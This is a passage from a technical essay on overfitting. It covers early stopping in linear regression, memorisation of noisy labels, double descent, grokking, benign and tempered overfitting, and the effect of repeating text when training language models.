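$$\text{expected squared error} = (1-u)^2 w^2 + u^2 v.$$

The $w^2$ term is squared bias, which falls from $w^2$ to zero. The $v$ term is variance, which rises from zero to $v$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the best fraction and the time at which training reaches it:

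$$u^* = \frac{w^2}{w^2 + v}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{w^2}{v}\right).$$

If there is any noise, $u^*$ is below 1 and the best stopping time is finite. The error at that time is $w^2v/(w^2+v)$. It then rises towards $v$ as training continues, which is $1 + v/w^2$ times as large.

Along this direction, the training loss exceeds its minimum by $\lambda(1-u)^2\hat w^2$, which keeps shrinking both before and after $u^*$. The generalisation gap doesn't reveal the turning point either. By Efron's covariance formula, this direction adds $2u\sigma^2/n$ to the expected gap, and this term grows steadily from the first step, whether predictions are improving or getting worse.

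### A mild decline and a severe one

Let $w^2 = 1$, so that the untrained model has an error of 1. If $v = 0.25$, the best fraction is 0.8. The error falls from 1 to 0.2 at that fraction, then rises to 0.25 by the end of training. In this weak form of the effect, training too long raises the error, but the fully trained model is still far better than the untrained one.

If $v = 4$, the best fraction is only 0.2. The error falls from 1 to 0.8 at that point, returns to 1 at $u = 2u^* = 0.4$, and then climbs to 4. This is the strong form, in which the final model is worse than the untrained one. It occurs whenever $v > w^2$, meaning that the noise in the estimate is larger than the weight being estimated. At the best stopping point, 64% of the reducible training loss along this direction remains, compared with 4% when $v = 0.25$, so an engineer who saw only the training curve would probably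 think the run had barely begun.

These figures are averages over samples. In a single sample, the weight moves straight from 0 to $\hat w$, and the error rises only if the weight overshoots $w$ or moves away from it from the start. With normal noise, this happens in about 52% of samples when $v = 0.25$ and 81% when $v = 4$. In a regression with many directions, these chance effects partly average out.

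More data reduce the decline. Since $v$ is proportional to $1/n$, sixteen times as many cases would turn the severe example into the mild one. With enough data, the decline may be too small to notice. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, analysed linear regression with $d$ weights and repeated passes over $N$ cases, assuming that the inputs vary appreciably in every direction. At first, each additional pass helps almost as much as fresh data. Once the number of passes far exceeds $\log N$, the excess error levels off near $\sigma^2 d/(2N)$, the error from completely fitting the noise in every direction (their loss is half the squared error). However, they retuned the learning rate for each number of passes, and a lower rate can offset longer training, so their result would hide some of the decline that a fixed rate would show.

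The effect depends on reusing data. In the derivation, the weight moves towards $\hat w$ because the same error $e$ is present in every pass, whereas in single-pass training the noise differs at every step.

### Why common patterns come before noise

A regression has many directions, all trained for the same time. Directions with a large spread approach their final weights first, because $u = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, and have the most accurate estimates, because $v = \sigma^2/(n\lambda)$. Early training therefore picks up mostly signal.

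Spread is large when many examples share a pattern. Suppose a spam filter trains on 10,000 emails, with each word coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A word that appears in 3,000 emails has a spread of 0.3, while a word that happens to appear in 11 has a spread of 0.0011. If we treat the words as separate directions, the filter learns the common word's weight about 270 times faster and estimates it with about 1/270 of the variance.

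When a model learns a pattern depends on how widespread it is in the training data, not on whether it is real. The model therefore learns rare but real patterns late, along with the noise, and misses them if training stops early.

The following example has 100 cases, $\sigma^2 = 1$, and three directions that each have a true weight of 1. Spreads of 0.04 and 0.0025 reproduce the mild and severe declines above.

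| Time | Error, λ = 1 | Error, λ = 0.04 | Error, λ = 0.0025 | Total error | Training loss above minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.073 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.44 | 0.034 |
| 70 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.009 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.99 | 0.002 |
| No limit | 0.01 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.26 | 0 |

The total error is lowest around time 70. By then, training has removed more than 99% of the reducible training loss. Removing the rest roughly quadruples the total error, and almost all of the increase comes from the direction with the smallest spread.

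Adding up the three errors equally is right if future cases vary equally along all three directions. In general, an error in a weight matters in proportion to $s$, the population's spread along that weight's direction, so a fully fitted direction adds $s\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$ to the population risk. If $s = \lambda$, every direction adds $\sigma^2/n$, or 0.01 here, and even the third direction does little harm. If $s = 1$, the third direction adds 4, which is 400 times as much. The training inputs hardly vary along it, so very different weights fit them almost equally well. In this case future inputs do vary along it, so a wrong weight produces large errors.

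Such mismatches arise by chance when there are almost as many inputs as cases. With 100 cases and 90 independent inputs of variance 1, the random-matrix formula that Advani and Saxe use gives a smallest sample spread of about $(1-\sqrt{0.9})^2 \approx 0.0026$, although the population's spread is 1 in every direction. They find that overtraining is worst when the number of inputs equals the number of cases. In directions where the sample has zero spread, the weight never changes from its initial value. Noise cannot harm it, but training cannot correct a bad starting value, so large initial weights do lasting damage when data are scarce.

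Each direction has its own best stopping time, about 5, 40 and 89 in the table, so any single time is a compromise, though one that often adds little error. In Advani and Saxe's setting, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, stopping at the best single time gave an error within 3% of the lowest that any algorithm could reach. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) extends the analysis to spreads that follow a power law. There too, test error is the sum of a falling bias and a rising variance, and the best stopping time is earlier when labels are noisier.

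### The order of learning in real networks

Many neural networks, like linear regressions, learn shared patterns first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real images with training on random labels or random inputs. After one epoch of training from each of 100 random starting points, the networks consistently got the same real images right and the same ones wrong, which suggests that the easy images fitted patterns that a network finds quickly. Noisy examples differed much less in difficulty. Enlarging the dataset also lengthened training much more for noisy data than for real data, as expected if a network has to store noisy examples one by one.

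Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed this process on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They gave a fixed share of the training images a wrong label and trained a network with two hidden layers for 200 epochs. With 40% wrong labels, test accuracy peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5. At that point the network still predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. Memorisation of the wrong labels became noticeable around epoch 12 and was half complete by epoch 20. By the end, training accuracy on the noisy labels had reached 98.7%, and test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%, not far above the 60% or so expected from copying the label of the most similar training image.

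With correct labels, test accuracy barely changed, from a best of 98.6% to 98.5% at the end of training. With 80% of labels wrong, it fell from 86.3% to 20.0%, still above the 10% expected from guessing. With every label wrong, final test accuracy was 0.5%, far below guessing, because a network trained on labels that are never right learns to avoid the correct answer. The experiment used one architecture, and real labelling errors are rarely this random.

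A network can also learn in the same order without lasting harm. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer to nearly all of the mislabelled training problems, although they had never seen those answers. They later memorised the wrong answers, but remained nearly perfect on the clean training problems and the validation problems. They had stored nearly all of the errors as exceptions that did not affect other problems.

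Networks often learn the signal before the noise, but the order depends on the task and the training method. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks learning modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) fitted noisy labels before clean ones when every update used the full training set. The proposed explanation is that each noisy example can contribute a larger gradient. The same reversal appeared in a three-layer network on MNIST, where simple shared patterns are plentiful, so it is probably not due only to the rule of modular arithmetic being hard to see in the raw inputs. Full-batch training is also the procedure closest to gradient flow, so an analysis cannot treat the use of small random batches as a minor detail.

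### Where the linear picture stops

The derivation assumes that the directions and their spreads stay fixed. This is true for linear regression and kernel methods (which are linear in a fixed set of features), and approximately true for networks so wide that their features barely change. In most networks, training also changes the features, so a direction that starts with little spread can gain more, and the separate exponential curves no longer apply.

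Stacking several linear layers links how fast the directions are learned. Advani and Saxe show that, from small initial weights, such a network learns slowly at first and all its directions share a common speed factor. Directions with small spread are still learned last. Nonlinear networks have no comparably simple solution. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, tracked a network's tangent kernel, a matrix that records how an update driven by one example changes the outputs for others. At its peak, the change was 4.8 times the size of the original matrix. They prove that, for squared loss, changes in the training predictions still exactly determine changes in the test predictions. However, calculating that relationship requires the path that training took, so the theorem does not give a stopping time in advance.

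Test accuracy doesn't fall in some networks trained on noisy labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of automobiles randomly labelled as cats or dogs, then tested them on new images of cats and dogs. Small or shallow networks, and models with fixed features, lost test accuracy as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting every random label, and early stopping gave no visible benefit. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also randomised the labels of some cats and dogs, so that the noise wasn't confined to images unlike those in the test, and report the same pattern.

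Their theory shows how this can happen even with fixed features. They study a kernel with one component that learns the rule shared by all the examples and another that can fit each training label separately. The second component fits part of every label, so when training has fitted all the labels exactly, the fraction $u$ along a shared direction is $\lambda/(\lambda + b)$, in suitable units, rather than 1. Here $b$ is the strength of the label-fitting component relative to the shared one. The best fraction, derived earlier, has the same form, with the ratio of noise to signal in place of $b$. If $b$ is at least as large as that ratio, $u$ never exceeds its best value during training.

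For a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random labels, classification error never rises as long as

$$b \ge \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1,$$

which is 0.94 for 10% random labels and 5.3 for 50%. At exactly this value, the fully trained model is better than any other kernel in the family stopped at any time. Above it, performance also improves until the end, but the model learns too little of the shared rule. A test curve that never turns upward can therefore belong to a model that is well short of the best.

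Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that deep networks reach this balance, and they leave open how feature learning might produce it. They also cite two theoretical analyses from 2025 of shallow networks whose features change, and both found that fitting noisy labels eventually hurts. This finding agrees with the results from their own shallow networks and with the steep decline that Baygorrea and Gomes reported. Depth and size seem to matter, but nobody has yet derived when they prevent the decline.

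### Training on an estimate of population risk

Litman and Guo also propose a way to avoid fitting noise without choosing a stopping time. For each parameter, their rule compares the gradients from the $b$ examples in a batch (this $b$ is a batch size, unrelated to the ratio above). It updates the parameter only if

$$(\text{mean gradient})^2 > \frac{\text{variance of the gradients}}{b-1}.$$

The left side minus the right side equals the average product of gradients over all pairs of different examples. It is positive when a step that helps one example tends to help the others too. If five examples have gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the variance is zero, so the parameter moves. If the gradients are 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the threshold is 4/4 = 1. The squared mean does not exceed the threshold, so the parameter does not move. Ordinary gradient descent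 would make the same update in both cases, even though a single example produces the whole update in the second.

Litman and Guo added the rule to AdamW, a widely used optimiser. On a differential equation with noisy starting data, the best-tuned AdamW needed 2.4 times as many iterations as the modified version to reach a target error. On modular division, which networks often memorise long before they generalise, the modified version reached 95% held-out accuracy at step 5,950 instead of step 29,450. They also fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model on pairs of ranked answers, with 30% of the rankings reversed. Accuracy in picking the preferred answer rose from 56.6% to 64.1%.

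These results are promising, but they come from small problems. The guarantee behind the rule requires the current batch to be independent of all the data already used in training, and it no longer holds when data is repeated. Litman and Guo offer corrections for repeated data, but the exact result applies to fresh batches, where overfitting is least of a problem.

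## Why some very large models fit noise with little harm

In the regression examples above, fitting all the noise in a sample often made predictions much worse, but some large networks fit every training example and still predict well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) drew wide attention to this with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same hyperparameters. These results are for two of the networks, trained without data augmentation or a penalty on the weights.

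| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | Real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

The Inception network has about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 per training image. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the real ones by only a small constant factor. A larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million randomly labelled ImageNet images from 1,000 classes.

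The experiment ruled out several explanations of why the networks do well on real labels. A class of models that can fit any labelling has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, so the bound given earlier only limits the error to at most 100%. The VC dimension fails for the same reason. Uniform stability, a measure of how much an algorithm's output can change when one training case changes, doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't explain the difference between the first two rows of the table. Explicit regularisation (deliberate restraints such as weight penalties and data augmentation) helped but wasn't necessary. Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with both restraints and about 3 points lower without either.

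The experiment shows that networks can fit noise, but it does not show that noise is harmless. CIFAR-10's real labels contain few errors, so a network that fits them all has fitted little label noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from guessing.

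### Double descent

Sohl-Dickstein's toy example shows how a larger model can fit noise with less harm than a smaller one. He fitted curves to ten data points by training only the weights on a set of fixed random functions of the input, called random features. With 4 parameters, the curve was too simple to pass through all the points but followed them smoothly. With 10, it passed through every point but took extreme values elsewhere. With 10,000, it also passed through every point and was smooth in between.

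A model with ten parameters normally has only one exact fit to ten data points, however wild that fit is. With 10,000 parameters it has infinitely many, so the result depends on which one training finds. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that in linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector). The weights stay at zero in directions where the training data do not vary.

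Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, gave the name "double descent" to test error that falls, rises and then falls again as model size increases. They trained random-feature models on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. As they added features, test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit the training data exactly and was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then shrank.

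Directions with almost no spread in the sample cause the peak, just as they cause the severe declines in the gradient-flow derivation. For $n$ cases and $p$ independent normal inputs of variance 1, noise increases the expected error by $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$ when $p < n-1$, and by $\sigma^2 n/(p-n-1)$ when $p > n+1$. With 100 cases and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the increase is 1.0 for 50 inputs, 10 for 90, 11 for 110, 1.0 for 200 and 0.11 for 1,000.

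Less noise doesn't guarantee a good model. With 1,000 equally strong inputs and 100 cases, the smallest-norm solution shrinks each true weight to a tenth of its size on average, which loses most of the signal. The second descent reaches a low error only if small-norm solutions suit the problem, as they did on MNIST.

Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for two-layer networks. With 4,000 images and ten classes, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. They estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet. Many ImageNet models had fewer, so the classical U-shaped curve was still the better guide for them. Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent for random forests, but they measured size first by the number of leaves in a tree and then by the number of trees. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg,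 Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reports that Curth and colleagues showed in 2023 that several of the non-neural curves become U-shaped when plotted against an effective number of parameters. That reanalysis did not cover deep networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that double descent in deep networks occurs over training time as well as model size. According to *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023), test loss can fall, rise as the network overfits, and fall again in the same run, and the amount of label noise affects how strongly this happens. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Test error fell a second time within 4,000 epochs only in networks wide enough to interpolate the training data.

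Nobody has fully explained the second descent during training. One possible contributor also appears in linear regression, where the error along each direction falls and then rises. If the model overfits along one direction before it has learned the signal along a slower one, the total error can fall twice.

### Grokking

Grokking also involves late improvement on test data, but without the early success and decline seen in double descent during training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small datasets generated by exact rules. In some runs, a network fitted its training set while its test accuracy was still at chance, and reached perfect test accuracy much later. Networks trained on smaller datasets needed more training before they generalised.

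Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay in grokking by plotting loss against the norm of the weights. Training loss is low for every norm above some value, which makes its curve L-shaped, while test loss is low only in a middle range, which makes its curve U-shaped. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at once but generalise only after a weight penalty has slowly shrunk the weights into that range. They used this account to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found grokking in other kinds of model and proposed a mechanism that also relies on a complexity penalty, but did not claim that every case needs one.

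Before it generalises, a grokking network fits its training data exactly but predicts no better than chance on new data. An exact fit therefore does not guarantee good predictions, even when the training data contain no errors.

### How weak features absorb noise

Linear regression shows how an exact fit to noisy labels can be nearly harmless. In this example, $n$ cases have a few strong features $X$, which carry the signal, and $q$ weak features $Z$, which are pure noise. Each weak feature has variance $\kappa/q$, so their total variance is $\kappa$ for any $q$. If $q$ is larger than $n$, the model can fit every label. Training from zero then finds the exact fit with the smallest $\|\beta\|^2 + \|\gamma\|^2$, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights on the strong and weak features, respectively.

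The weak features have to fit whatever the strong ones leave over, $r = y - X\beta$. The smallest weights that do this have squared length

$$\|\gamma\|^2 = r^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} r.$$

Each diagonal entry of $ZZ^\top$ adds up $q$ squares that average $\kappa/q$, so it is close to $\kappa$. Each off-diagonal entry compares the weak features of two different cases. These are unrelated, so the entry averages zero and has a typical size of $\kappa/\sqrt q$. When $q$ is very large, the matrix is close to $\kappa$ times the identity, and $\|\gamma\|^2$ is close to $\|r\|^2/\kappa$. Training therefore minimises $\|\beta\|^2 + \|y - X\beta\|^2/\kappa$, which has the same solution as minimising

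$$\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \kappa\|\beta\|^2.$$

The model's weights on the strong features are almost the same as those from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The model has no explicit penalty, but the weak features have the effect of a penalty equal to their total variance.

At a training case, the weak features contribute exactly the leftover $r_i$, noise included. A new case has fresh values of the weak features, unrelated to the old ones, so their contribution averages zero, with variance

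$$\frac{\kappa}{q}\,\|\gamma\|^2 \approx \frac{\|r\|^2}{q}.$$

This variance vanishes as $q$ grows. Kobak and colleagues proved the equivalence with ridge regression in 2020, and *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) restates their theorem.

In the three-direction example from the previous section, with 100 cases and spreads of 1, 0.04 and 0.0025, complete fitting gave a total error of 4.26 in the weights, and stopping at the best time gave 1.04. Adding a million weak features, each with a variance of one millionth, makes $\kappa = 1$. The model then keeps a fraction $n\lambda/(n\lambda + \kappa)$ of each least-squares weight, where $\lambda$ is the spread. These fractions are 0.99, 0.8 and 0.2, which are exactly the best ones for the three directions. The total error in the weights falls to 1.01, and the weak features add only about 0.0001 to the error at new cases. The model fits all 100 noisy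 labels and still predicts slightly better than the model stopped at the best time.

The benefit depends on both the number of weak features and their total variance. Using 200 weak features instead of a million, with the same total variance, would add roughly 1 to the error on new cases. With a million weak features and a total variance of 100, the model would shrink the real weights too much, and the error would be 2.17.

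Since the weak features already supply a penalty, adding another may make the total too large. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that the best extra penalty is the ideal total minus what the noise features supply. In the example the ideal total is 1, so if the weak features supplied 3, the best extra penalty would be −2. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) considers adding noise features on purpose and tuning their variance. With enough of them, performance approaches that of the best-tuned ridge regression on the strong features alone.

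### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm exact fit predicts almost as well as possible. List the population's spreads from largest to smallest as $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, and count the first $k$ directions as strong. Up to constant factors, the harm from noise is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right), \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

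The $k/n$ term is the usual error from estimating $k$ weights. $R_k$ is an effective number of weak directions. If they all have the same spread, $R_k$ equals the number of weak directions, so a million of them and 100 cases give $n/R_k = 0.0001$, as in the example. The $k$ directions with the largest spreads count as strong, where $k$ is the smallest number for which the remaining spreads add up to at least a constant times $n$ times the largest of those spreads.

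Overfitting is benign if both terms approach zero as the number of cases $n$ grows, and if the total spread is small compared with $n$ times the largest spread, so that the model doesn't shrink away the signal. In an infinite-dimensional problem where the spreads don't change with $n$, these conditions hold only if the spreads shrink slowly from one dimension to the next, within a narrow range of rates. They hold far more widely when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than $n$.

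New training examples usually have the same kind of input as the old ones, though, so the dimension stays fixed as the dataset grows. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues studied this case in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) and added a middle category. They define the categories by the limit of the expected error as the training set grows. The kernel row of the table applies to regression with no ridge penalty. In that row, $\lambda_i$ is the spread of the kernel's $i$-th direction and $\alpha > 1$.

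| | Benign | Tempered | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression error | Best possible | Finite but above the best | Infinite |
| Classification error | Best possible | Between the best and guessing | Same as guessing |
| Kernel spreads | $\lambda_i = i^{-1}\log^{-\alpha} i$ | $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$, error $\alpha\sigma^2$ | $\lambda_i = i^{-\log i}$, or faster decay |
| Examples | Some kernel smoothers that interpolate | One-nearest-neighbour, Laplace kernel | Gaussian kernel, models at the double-descent peak |

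The Laplace kernel has $\alpha = (d+1)/d$ for inputs of dimension $d$, so its error approaches $2\sigma^2$ in one dimension and $1.1\sigma^2$ in ten. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it closely. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes all these kernels benign, but they then no longer fit the training data exactly.

Mallinar and colleagues found that ordinary interpolating networks were tempered. They trained a network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 with some labels flipped. As the training set grew, test error levelled off above zero, and at a higher level when more labels were flipped. On house-number digits, networks stopped at the best time came close to benign behaviour. They also trained a small network on targets that were a constant 1 plus noise. It soon predicted nearly as well as possible,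 but once its training error fell below the noise level, its test error rose for the rest of the run. Tempered overfitting can therefore make predictions worse as training continues, though only to a limited extent.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the same categories in terms of information. If a random 10% of two-class labels are wrong, a model that fits them all must store about 0.47 bits of noise per label. Benign and tempered models store the same amount, but a fixed share of it affects a tempered model's predictions at new inputs, while for a benign model that share approaches zero. Measuring how much a model has memorised therefore can't distinguish benign models from tempered ones.

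*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that when training picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are normally distributed.

### The dispute over classical theory

Zhang and colleagues concluded that traditional measures of complexity cannot easily explain why large networks generalise. Experiments by Belkin and colleagues show that it is not safe to assume, as one textbook does, that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

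Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that older tools already explained these results. He traces double descent back to at least 1989, and reproduces benign overfitting with a degree-150 polynomial that penalises the coefficients of higher-power terms more heavily. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but training favours simple solutions among those that fit the data.

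The theory he relies on gives every possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If $k$ models share the weight equally, this bound is almost the same as the finite-class bound given earlier. Giving more weight to models with short descriptions yields a tighter bound for any trained network that compresses well, however many parameters it has. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

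This approach passes the test that Rademacher complexity failed. Describing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a model that fits them all needs at least about that many. The square root then exceeds 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. The bound is much less informative about large networks that fit many wrong labels with little harm than about those that learn from nearly clean ones. Storing the noise takes 0.47 bits per label, which makes the square root about 0.40. For a model that fits every label, the bound therefore can't fall below 40% error, however much data there is, although the best possible error is 10%.

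Researchers also disagree about where the preference for simple solutions comes from. Many credit the optimiser. Johannsen (2026) found in a small study, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, that training with small rather than large batches improved generalisation by a modest 1.61 percentage points. Wilson argues that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights in larger networks, so an optimiser needs no special bias to find them.

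*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for a hypothetical learner that picks weights at random from all those that fit the training data. If a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, the error of a random interpolating network of width $W$ and depth $D$ is at most of order $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithms. This is because a large network can reproduce a small one in a vast number of ways, which together outweigh the bad solutions. With a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels corrupted, the bound on the error is of order $W\varepsilon$. For a network of width 100, this bound is only informative if fewer than about 1% of labels are wrong. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but the result shows that good generalisation doesn't always require a clever optimiser.

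Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers, argue that benign interpolation doesn't refute the classical theorems. Those theorems give conditions under which a class of models is *guaranteed* to generalise under any distribution, and a class without the guarantee can still do well on particular data. But they also argue that the newer accounts have not replaced what the theorems provided. Low norm and short description length are properties of individual models, and they depend on how one chooses to write the models down. Wilson's bound is tight only if models that compress well under the chosen weights also fit the data, which is an assumption about the data. The main question is whether "real data have simple structure" is an explanation or itself needs explaining. Wilson has a good case that the mathematics is old, but Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that it doesn't explain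 why images or language should meet its assumption.

They also point out that if a model has zero training error, the gap between its training and test error is at least the lowest achievable error rate, so even the best possible model can have a large gap.

The three-direction example has the same property. The model stopped at the best time has an error of 0.98 on the training data and 2.04 on new cases, a gap of 1.06. The model with a million weak features, trained to the end, has a training error of zero and an error of 2.01 on new cases. Its gap of 2.01 is almost twice as large, but training it to the end raises the error on new cases by at most about 0.0001 compared with stopping at any earlier time, because each strong weight rises to its best value and stays there.

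## What changes and what stays the same across architectures

Training different kinds of model can test Sohl-Dickstein's claim that the strong version of Goodhart's law holds mostly regardless of architecture. Any flexible model can fit noise, but how it does so and which settings limit this depend on the kind of model.

| Model family | How the model fits noise | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Splits continue until a group holds one case and copies its label | Minimum group size, removal of weak splits |
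| Boosted trees | Later trees fit leftover errors that are mostly noise | Number of trees, learning rate |
| Kernel method | The prediction bends sharply to pass through each noisy label | Ridge penalty, kernel width |
| Convolutional network | The network stores individual mislabelled images | Training time, data augmentation, size and depth |
| Transformer language model | The model stores passages and becomes overconfident on new text | Passes over the text, noise in the input |

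A decision tree splits its data repeatedly and predicts the average label in each final group. If a group holds $m$ cases with the same true average, label noise adds $\sigma^2/m$ to the expected error there. A group of one therefore doubles the lowest possible error, $\sigma^2$, while a group of 20 adds 5%. The actual increase is larger, because the tree also uses the noisy labels to choose its splits.

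Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors, so the number of trees acts as training time. If every round captured the same share $s$ of what remained of a pattern, and the learning rate were $\nu$, the model would hold a fraction $1-(1-\nu s)^t$ of the pattern after $t$ rounds. This is the gradient-flow curve in discrete steps, so performance can peak and then fall for the same reason, though it often doesn't. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) noted that test error usually did not rise as boosted classifiers grew, and often kept falling after training error had reached zero.

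### Language models on repeated text

Most language models learn by next-token prediction, in which they assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Developers can largely avoid overfitting by training in a single pass, unless they have so little text that they must repeat it.

Four studies trained transformers on repeated text and tracked their loss on held-out text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, varied the amount of English web text and the model size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, followed one model for 100 epochs. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, repeated a small Korean web collection. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token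 Worth?*, used a billion tokens.

| Study | Distinct tokens | Parameters | Epoch of lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 10–100 million | 85 million | 14 to 9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 million | 11–680 million | 21 to 6 |
| Chen and colleagues | 75 million | 150 million | 16 |
| Shin and Kim | 7.4 million | 134 million | 5.3 |
| Shin and Kim | 7.4 million | 336 million | 4.7 |
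| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 127 million–2 billion | 15.3 to 3.6 |
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 14–59 million | No clear rise by epoch 64 |

In the runs by Yang and colleagues, training loss was still falling when validation loss began to rise. Chen and colleagues' model got worse for the remaining 84 epochs, and its final loss was well above its loss after one epoch. Shin and Kim's Korean runs had the least text and the steepest rise in loss, between 2.7 and 2.8 nats by epoch 32. For the larger model, this means the typical probability of the correct token fell about fifteenfold, from 0.75% to 0.05%. Shin and Kim ran each of these settings only once, but in three shorter runs of about 22 epochs, the larger model's loss rose by 2.5 nats on average. Lowering the learning rate during training reduced that rise only to 2.2 nats.

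Larger models reach their minimum loss after fewer epochs than smaller models trained on the same text, but that minimum can still be lower. Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens, the larger ones generally had lower minimum losses.

Chai and Xiong explain the size effect by comparing each repeated run with a run of equal length on fresh text. With $R$ epochs, $U$ distinct tokens and $N$ parameters in total, the extra loss from repetition was about

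$$0.0203\,z^{1.07} \text{ bits per byte}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U}.$$

For four epochs over a billion tokens, this gives 0.0015 for a model of 30 million parameters and 0.018 for one of 300 million. When Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs for web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 across models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

The effect of adding training text while keeping model size fixed is less clear. By Chai and Xiong's fit, ten times as much text should allow about three times as many epochs, although they derived the fit by varying model size. Yan and colleagues' theory also predicts that larger datasets support more repetition. But when Yang and colleagues increased the text tenfold, the best epoch moved earlier, from 14 to 9. This may be because they kept the learning rate constant and read the minimum off a single long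 run, whereas Chai and Xiong trained a separate model for each training length and lowered its learning rate towards the end. Yang and colleagues' best stopping point still came after more updates with the larger dataset, at about 6,900 instead of 1,100.

The order of repetition matters too. Chai and Xiong kept the text, model and number of epochs the same, but replaying each portion of the text many times in a row before moving on raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, spaced out the repeats of 0.8 billion tokens of maths by mixing in general web text. Their 100-million-parameter model reached its best maths score after about 30 epochs with 0.05 billion web tokens per epoch, and after about 175 epochs with 0.8 billion. They credit the spacing, but the web text also made the training data more varied, and even the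 smallest amount gave much better results than maths alone. The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay came from spacing.

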